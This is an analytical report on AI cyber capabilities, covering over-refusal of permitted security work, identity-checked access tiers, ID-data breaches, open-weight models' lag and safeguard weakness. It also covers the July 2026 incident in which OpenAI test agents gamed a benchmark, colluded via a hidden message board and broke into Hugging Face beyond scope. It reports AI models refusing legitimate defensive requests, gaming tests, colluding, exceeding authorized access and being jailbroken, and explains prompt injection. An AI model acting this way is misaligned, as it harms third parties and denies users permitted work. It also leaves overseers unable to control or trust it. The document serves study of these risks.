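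Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% (GPT-6 Astra) and 62% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the safe ones. Astra and Opus 5.5 both refused every safe request for a proof of concept and differed only on requests for explanations. Astra refused five of those 430 requests, while Opus 5.5 refused about half. Opus 5.5's extra refusals stopped no additional risky requests in this test, which suggests that Anthropic could avoid many of them with better filters.

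Proofs of concept are harder to sort. When two of Saebo's experts rated the same one, they agreed on whether it was safe only 82% of the time. If every proof of concept counted as risky, Astra's rate of wrong refusals would fall from 28% to about 1%. A filter based only on the request will therefore always make some decisions that a reasonable expert would object to.

Provider filters accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A provider can lift a filter for an approved customer, but OpenAI's August test suggests the model itself would still refuse the most advanced requests.

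These percentages do not measure how much of a working day a defender loses. Saebo and colleagues built their tasks from known flaws and practice challenges, and ran each model once. Several of them were staff of depthfirst, a security firm.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural set of 2,390 requests, which came from student teams defending live systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall, including 43.8% of requests to harden a system but none about analysing logs. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models are old and the users were students, but the effect may persist. Saebo and colleagues added four plausible explanations, such as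 a penetration test for a client, to a smaller set of requests, and Opus 5.5 completed fewer safe requests with each explanation.

Other measurements are less useful for judging everyday work. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) tested eight earlier models on harmless practice servers that appeared under the web addresses of real sites. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 100%, but few defenders disguise their test servers this way. Refusals are also easy to miscount. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) withdrew an earlier figure of 42% for Claude because it had counted service outages as refusals.

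In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people with penetration-testing experience what limited their use of language models. None of the answer categories was specific to refusals, so the results don't show how many respondents were limited by them.

For ordinary secure coding, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer Herman Õunapuu describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security problems in a product that Õunapuu controlled. The agent found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Õunapuu finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that this is one person's experience and that the post does not name the Claude model. However, the post collected over 500 points on the forum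 Hacker News, so the complaint evidently resonated with readers. Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test their own systems, so the filter wrongly blocked work that the policy permits.

Approval reduces such failures but does not eliminate them. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), practitioners complain that even after vetting, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Anthropic warns approved customers that its safeguards may still block permitted work while it refines them.

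### Who finds it hardest to qualify?

The checks favour people with a conventional career at an established firm. The companies currently offer few of the possible remedies in this table.

| Applicant | Main obstacle | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Neither company admits individuals to its tiers for developing exploits | A higher individual tier, confined to test systems |
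| New or small firm | Anthropic's route for small testing firms requires a year-old registration and two certified testers | Supervised access while the firm builds a record |
| Person without accepted documents | Anthropic requires a physical photo ID and may ask for a live selfie | A wider range of documents, or a check in person |
| Researcher known by a pseudonym | The name on the evidence must match the verified name | An independent body that privately confirms the link |
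| Defender outside favoured countries | Country and ownership rules, and sudden US orders | Advance notice, and exemptions for named organizations |

Suppose a researcher has reported security flaws under a pseudonym for ten years because criminals have threatened people who do this work. The researcher's public record is excellent evidence of skill and good conduct, but Anthropic cannot match it to a passport. This may not matter at the lowest tier, where a passport and a description of the work are enough, but it would at a higher tier. A professional body could check the passport and the record and tell the company only that both belong to the same person. The body would still know the researcher's name, so anyone unwilling to trust others with their name would remain excluded.

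OpenAI has said since April that it aims to decide access by automated criteria, which treat similar applicants alike and give quick answers. But a person needs to read unusual evidence, so a fair program also needs manual review. OpenAI kept a separate application form for its best security tools.

Individuals can join either company's lowest tier only if they pay for the service. Grants could cover a subscription for open-source maintainers, who often work unpaid. Anthropic's free scans of open-source projects may help them more, because a maintainer who receives a good report may not need a less restricted model.

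A defender in an excluded country cannot buy access. Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. RUSI's *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’* (2026) raises the possibility that US export controls will lead to even more staggered releases.

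### The risk of handing over a passport

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a company called Persona to check identity documents. Customers therefore have to trust Persona as well as the AI company, and if their data leaks, they cannot easily change their face or date of birth.

A breach at another verification company, IDScan, exposed millions of driver's licence scans. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) puts the number at more than 153 million, from the United States and Canada, and reports that a criminal service called Nexus offered them for sale. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) gives a figure of at least 13 to 15 million, from the company's notice to state authorities, and reports that the breach lasted at least several months. The true scale is uncertain because the higher figure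 comes from the criminals' marketplace and the lower one from an unfinished investigation. IDScan learned of the breach on about the day Krebs first reported it, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026).

IDScan mainly serves businesses such as entertainment venues and car rental firms, and Krebs does not link Persona to the breach. But on 23 November, members of Congress wrote to Persona, IDScan and three other verification companies to ask how they secure, share and retain personal data.

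Such a breach also weakens identity checks. An impostor can use the real name and licence number on a stolen scan to pass a check that relies on the document alone. Requiring a live selfie makes this harder, but users' face images could then be stolen in a later breach.

Better design can reduce the risk considerably. *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026) mentions encrypted vaults and tokenized records, which replace the image of a document with a code. Shorter retention also helps, since thieves cannot steal a scan that the company has deleted. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) argues that the breach strengthens the case for digital credentials, which can let people prove a fact about themselves without sharing a copy of their ID. OpenAI's rules for organizations currently reject digital IDs.

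Any identity gate carries some risk, because someone has to examine the customer's identity document once and the provider has to keep enough information to recognize a banned customer who returns.

### The dispute over data retention

Security firms object to retention because their prompts can contain more sensitive information than a passport. A record of an agent's work may include a client's source code, passwords and a list of unfixed flaws. A previously unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to InternetUA. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the offensive-security firm Crowdfense, told the outlet that the firm uses hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, and searches for flaws and develops exploits on local systems.

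This worry extends beyond firms with such valuable secrets. In Yu and colleagues' survey, a third of the respondents who used language models said data and compliance limits held them back. Yu and colleagues recruited respondents through security communities and personal contacts, and more than a third of respondents did not work in security roles, so the share among professional firms could be quite different.

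Anthropic says it needs the records to monitor and limit misuse. This is reasonable, since a filter that keeps no record can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists accepting closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters.

Some organizations can keep their exemption from retention, so Õunapuu's complaint that the program makes customers give up any exemption is too broad. But a lone developer without an exemption must accept retention or go without access.

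Anthropic's planned customer-controlled storage would avoid collecting many companies' unpatched flaws in one place, where they would be a valuable target for thieves. But a customer who controls the records might delete evidence of abuse, so the arrangement would need logs that the customer cannot alter and a way for Anthropic to inspect the parts its monitors flag. The remaining disagreement is over that inspection, because a firm that has promised its clients that no outsider will read their data cannot accept human review, wherever the files are stored.

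### When the defender waits and the attacker does not

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and moved through its internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company tried to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

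*The safety penalty*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, says the switch delayed the response, though Hugging Face does not say by how much. Cisco Talos also notes that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital in the same position might have had to read the log by hand.

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own agents in an internal security test, so no access gate applied to them. Criminals who want the strongest hosted models do face delays and refusals, but those who settle for an open-weight model face neither. The defender loses the same hours whichever kind of model the attacker uses.

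Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is too slow for a weekend intrusion. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval for Mythos models. Defenders can avoid much of this delay by applying before they need help. Hugging Face advises them to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Cisco Talos suggests measuring how often a model refuses and automatically sending refused requests to a less restricted model, although this means maintaining a second system.

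Providers could also offer emergency access. A hospital that had already verified its identity could immediately get a few days of help with reading logs and malware, but no tools for attacking other systems. An impostor would gain little from this access, and the provider could complete the full review afterwards. A hospital that had never enrolled would still have to prove its identity during an attack.

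### What a refused firm loses

Yu and colleagues also measured how much a language model helps a penetration tester. They paired 40 participants by experience, gave one person in each pair an AI agent, and had everyone test the same kind of network for eight hours. Those with the agent made 15.3 valid findings on average, and those without it made 5.6. A client comparing a report from each group would probably notice the difference.

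A firm that OpenAI or Anthropic refuses would lose only part of this advantage, because it could still use an open-weight model. The participants used one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely interrupted authorized tests. The firm would lose the difference between such a model and the best hosted one, and no comparable experiment has measured that difference.

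Access gates can also help larger firms sell to their smaller rivals. OpenAI lets some security vendors build its cyber models into their products, so a small firm without access may have to buy those products from a competitor.

Published criteria and quick reviews would help small firms that already deserve approval, but not firms with no record, because any gate that relies on past work as evidence of good faith favours older firms. A provider could reduce this disadvantage by letting a new firm use the agent in a closed environment that reaches only one consenting client's network. The firm could then build a record, but its older competitors would have better tools until it did.

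## Do open-weight models make access gates pointless?

Open-weight models weaken access gates but do not make them pointless. In late 2026 the best ones were about five to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. They could take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. The best open-weight model failed to take over a harder network built by the UK government's testers, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took it over in every completed run. A gate on the strongest closed models can therefore still delay the hardest attacks. It does little to stop easy ones, because an abuser turned away by OpenAI or Anthropic can download a model that is good enough for those.

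### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Evaluators usually measure open-weight models' lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many tests of general ability and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That month CAISI (2026), the US government's model-testing body, put one of those models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December. Each evaluator chooses its own tests, so it is not surprising that their estimates differ by a few months.

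The most detailed results on cyber skills come from the UK AI Security Institute. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, some fit for a novice and some for an expert with ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few ranges and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI put the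 overall lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025.

Stronger open-weight models followed. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. In November another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. The defences include real-time antivirus software and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one range, Kimi finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too small a difference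 to show that either is better.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | Not named | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
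| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

Other testers also found rapid progress. Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

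### Why five months can be a large gap

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates both the lag and the difference in scores from one general index. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. But by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60, nine points higher.

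Each month of lag represents more index points when closed models improve faster. Epoch AI found that its four-month lag came to 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models began to gain four points a month instead of two and the lag stayed the same, the gap would double to 16 points.

An overall score can also hide whether a model ever completes an attack. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that OpenAI also used for Astra. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But the test gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like on the target, so it would be of little use to an intruder who wants a hospital's records. The most capable closed models reached that stage in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

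The hardest range, Zero Energy, shows the same kind of threshold. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released two months before Astra, never solved it, and neither did Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5. OpenAI's models went from never solving the range to solving it in every completed run within one summer, so the whole jump fits within a five-month lag.

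### Cheap to run and hard to restrain

Open-weight models cost less than the closed models they match. According to AISI, a long attack run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

Low prices partly make up for low reliability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models, but an attacker can afford to try ten times. A failed attempt on a real network, however, may alert the defenders. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it probably overstates how well a model that fails often would do in a real attack.

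The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so most users rent access from a hosting company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year or less.

Safeguards do little to limit open-weight models. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy or screen its output, and anyone with the weights can often undo the model's refusal training with little effort.

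Many abusers would not need to change the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing on the new ranges. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of other open-weight models also found weak safeguards. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

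### How much harm does a gate still prevent?

A simple model shows how substitution reduces the effect of a gate:

share of harm prevented = share of abusers blocked × (1 − relative usefulness of the substitute)

An open-weight model's relative usefulness is the harm a blocked abuser can do with it, as a fraction of the harm they could have done with the gated model. Suppose the gate blocks 80% of abusers. If the best open-weight model is 60% as useful to them, the gate prevents 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, of the harm. If it is 95% as useful, the gate prevents 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the share of abusers a gate blocks or the relative usefulness of open-weight models.

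The formula assumes that every blocked abuser switches to an open-weight model. Some will give up, particularly amateurs who don't know how to set up an agent with a downloaded model. The next table multiplies the substitute's usefulness by the share of blocked abusers who switch to it. It again uses illustrative numbers and a gate that blocks 80%.

| Usefulness of the substitute | All switch | 90% switch | 60% switch |
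|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% prevented | 37% prevented | 51% prevented |
| 95% | 4% prevented | 12% prevented | 34% prevented |

When the substitute is nearly as good, most of the remaining benefit comes from people who don't bother to switch, and they are probably not the ones who would do the most damage. The formula also treats all abusers as equally harmful, but identity checks mainly stop the careless ones. If the blocked 80% would have caused only half of the harm, the 32% in the first example falls to 20%.

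A single figure for usefulness also averages over very different jobs. A downloaded model can be as good as any for attacking a clinic with old software and one shared password, but useless against a network like Zero Energy. If 90% of harm comes from targets like the clinic, the downloaded model is 90% as useful overall and the gate prevents 8% of the harm. All of that 8% is harm to well-defended targets, where the gate is as effective as if no substitute existed. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings, which suggests that easy targets are the larger group. Power grids and banks are fewer, but one successful attack on them may do enough damage to make up for that.

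The answer also changes every few months. In June, no open-weight model could match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, but by November one could. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore prevents much less harm now than it did at first, while restricting GPT-6 Cyber probably still prevents a good deal.

### What defenders did with the head start

Even a gate that open-weight models will eventually make useless can be worthwhile if defenders repair their systems in the meantime. Anthropic reported in June that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Neither this figure nor the later count of 129,000 shows how many flaws the partners fixed. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

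Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given one of the few figures for repairs. It fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Firefox users were still vulnerable in the autumn because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. The time between a fix appearing in public code and the update reaching users is called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox during that gap.

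The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to find an exploit. In one attempt, the model noticed an upcoming fix for a memory bug and worked out how to use the bug to read and change the browser's memory. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the target file, so it diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed, and added stages to the exploit until it had a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited it.

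GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The quickest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 in all, mostly on preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so a beginner could not have repeated the work for $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Another $100,000 of attempts against Chrome failed.

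Keeping source code private does not close the patch gap. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model turned eight of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, and nobody seems to have tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

The more flaws the partners in a project like Glasswing fix, the more published fixes attackers can study, which leaves anyone who installs updates slowly worse off until they catch up. Firefox now ships updates every week, but a hospital may have to test an update for months before installing it on a scanner, and the head start doesn't protect the scanner during that time. jyn, a software developer who thinks the time for Glasswing and Daybreak is running out, also considers deploying the fixes to be the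 remaining hard part. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers move fixes into releases faster and keep them private until they can ship them.

### How Anthropic's forecast has fared

Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On 29 September, less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3.

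Other evidence suggests this was a little early. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Abdullahi reports Z.ai's own results, which put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag would make GLM-5.3 comparable to models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better candidate, given AISI's results. Its weights came out in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after the forecast.

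On either view, the first such open-weight model arrived sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic allowed. The forecast was also right about safeguards. It is less clear that "many" companies have reached that level, since the evidence for open-weight models covers only two, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Both used fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers, so stopping this might lengthen the next head start.

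Glasswing's partners had five to seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. That is enough time for a browser maker with automatic updates to fix many flaws, though Anthropic itself said the project as a whole had not yet done enough.

### The case that gates mainly hinder defenders

Some people in the field think that the danger of open-weight models was exaggerated and that defenders benefit from having them. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed.

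The month then became known as "Black October" because of a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab. The number of reported hacks also rose. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert points out that finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm. An attacker with the Firefox exploit, for instance, still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

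The events of autumn 2026 cannot show what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April, because defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos Preview by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If little happened in September, such models may be less dangerous than people feared, or the head start may have worked. The disclosures of October are ambiguous too, because people often report a flaw so that the software's owner can fix it.

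OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5, which sceptics also cite, doesn't show what would happen without safeguards against writing exploits, because the public version had them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

The formula for harm also applies to honest users. The benefit that defenders lose equals the share of them the gate blocks, multiplied by one minus the substitute's usefulness to them. As open-weight models improve, a blocked hospital tester loses less, just as a blocked criminal does. But applicants still have to hand over passports, wait for reviews and accept data retention, however good the substitute becomes. When the substitute is 95% as useful, a gate may impose these burdens on everyone for very little benefit.

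An open-weight substitute may also be less useful to a defender than to a criminal, who doesn't need a purchasing department's approval to use it. A hospital, for example, may have rules against sending data to a Chinese company, or may lack staff who can run a large model on its own servers.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defence more widely, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, calls this overstated because ransomware crews can change tactics in a week and hospitals cannot. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after a break-in at the company supports Delangue's argument, but its staff are unusually capable, and Papadatos is probably right about most hospitals.

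The critics' case is therefore strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have, because gating those stops few abusers and puts most of the burden on defenders without good alternatives. The case is weakest for abilities that only closed models have, such as those behind Astra's success on Zero Energy, because a criminal cannot get them by downloading another model.

### Why the federal framework leaves open models out

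The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release applies only to closed models. Axios reports that the text explicitly rules out reading it to restrict open models after their release. Officials told AI companies at an August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Ten days later, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open-weight models.

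Excluding open-weight models is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. A government can ask OpenAI to add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after release, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw one. With an open-weight model, the last chance to act is before release. Early access to an open-weight model would also help defenders more, because attackers will soon have the same model and be able to remove any safeguards. Thirty days would let browser and operating system makers run the model on their own code and start fixing the flaws it finds.

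The main practical objection is that the framework would miss the open-weight models that led these cyber tests. Chinese companies developed all of them and have no obligation to submit them to a voluntary US review. The review would instead delay releases from American developers such as Nvidia, whose models did not lead the tests. If it made those developers less competitive, more users might move to Chinese models. Limiting the review to models that outperform every existing open-weight model would avoid most of this burden, since it would delay a US release only when that release gave attackers something new.

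Developers of open-weight models can voluntarily delay a release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. KrASIA reported at the launch that Z.ai also limited the most sensitive cyber functions at first to selected partners and verified users, in what it called a "trusted access" program. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Many organizations also need much longer than two weeks to install a patch.

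### Could hosting companies check their customers?

A company that rents out access to an open-weight model controls its servers just as OpenAI does. It could verify customers, screen requests with classifiers and ban abusers. Such companies handle a large volume of use. One of them, Fireworks, processes about 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

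Hosts show little sign of looking for this kind of abuse. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, while building attacks on six versions of Firefox, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise, but in other respects it looked like a real attack. A host that monitored for exploit development could at least have asked who they were.

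No US rule requires companies that host open-weight models to check who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed customer checks for cloud companies in 2024, but the proposal never became law. Hosts also compete on price, since they run the same weights and offer nearly identical products. A host that demanded a passport would lose customers to its competitors, and an abuser needs only one lax host. Hosts would therefore adopt checks only if the law required them or the larger companies agreed to them, and even then some hosts abroad would not be covered.

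Determined attackers could avoid hosts. A state-backed team has its own servers, and a criminal group can rent computing power and install the model itself. People without the skill or money to do that would have to use a model that runs on a home computer, which may be up to a year behind the frontier instead of about five months, on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Checks by hosts would therefore lengthen the delay for the abusers who are already easiest to stop. In the earlier example with a substitute that is 95% as useful, suppose that 60% of blocked abusers switch to it instead of 90% because of these checks. The harm prevented would rise from 12% to 34%, but only if the people who gave up would have done as much damage as the rest.

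These checks would also affect defenders who moved to open-weight models because closed models refused to help them. Herman Õunapuu, for instance, would have faced a second obstacle if the EU host of GLM 5.3 had asked for a passport before allowing any security work. A host could reduce the problem by leaving code review and patching open to everyone and asking for identification only when a customer's agent starts to build working exploits.

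## Does vetting the user control what the agent does?

Vetting a customer does little to control the agent, because an agent working for an honest customer can still do things that nobody asked for. OpenAI's own researchers were running the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and those researchers would have passed any identity check. A provider that offers a less restricted model therefore also needs controls on where the agent runs, what it may do and who can stop it.

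### How an honest customer gets an unsafe run

Suppose the hospital's penetration tester has passed every check and holds written permission to test the patient-records server. She gives the agent this goal in the evening and goes home.

The agent may misread its scope. If a billing company's server is on the same network, the agent may treat it as part of the hospital. The agent may also understand the limit and exceed it anyway. If the records server is secure but the agent finds a stray password for the billing company, it may use that password as another way in to reach its goal.

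Text that the agent reads can also mislead it. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a file on the server that looks like an order from the tester may change what the agent does next. Attackers sometimes plant such text, which is called prompt injection.

The billing company has not consented to any of this, and the tester's passport and certificates do not help it.

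### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

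OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

The agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 July, one agent found that it could create directories there and that other agents could read the names, so it left a request for help as a directory name. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board, and about 1,200 eventually joined.

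The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit the flags, because a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks immediately. Instead, the agents searched for details of the scoring system, and some searched Hugging Face.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had left exposed online. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated data, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July.

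The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Messages from other agents helped override these doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to harm outside systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. A few agents refused to take part.

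A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the package server, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and restarted the tests. A security alert went off on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

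OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the company improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

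The incident does not show how often a customer's agent would behave this way. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the usual safeguards were off. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can use. API customers usually write their own instructions and may build their own harness, so they may not get the same reduction. Those in a permissive tier also lose some of the classifiers that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

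### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar trouble on a smaller scale in the company's own tests, where Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in four cases. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a batch that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

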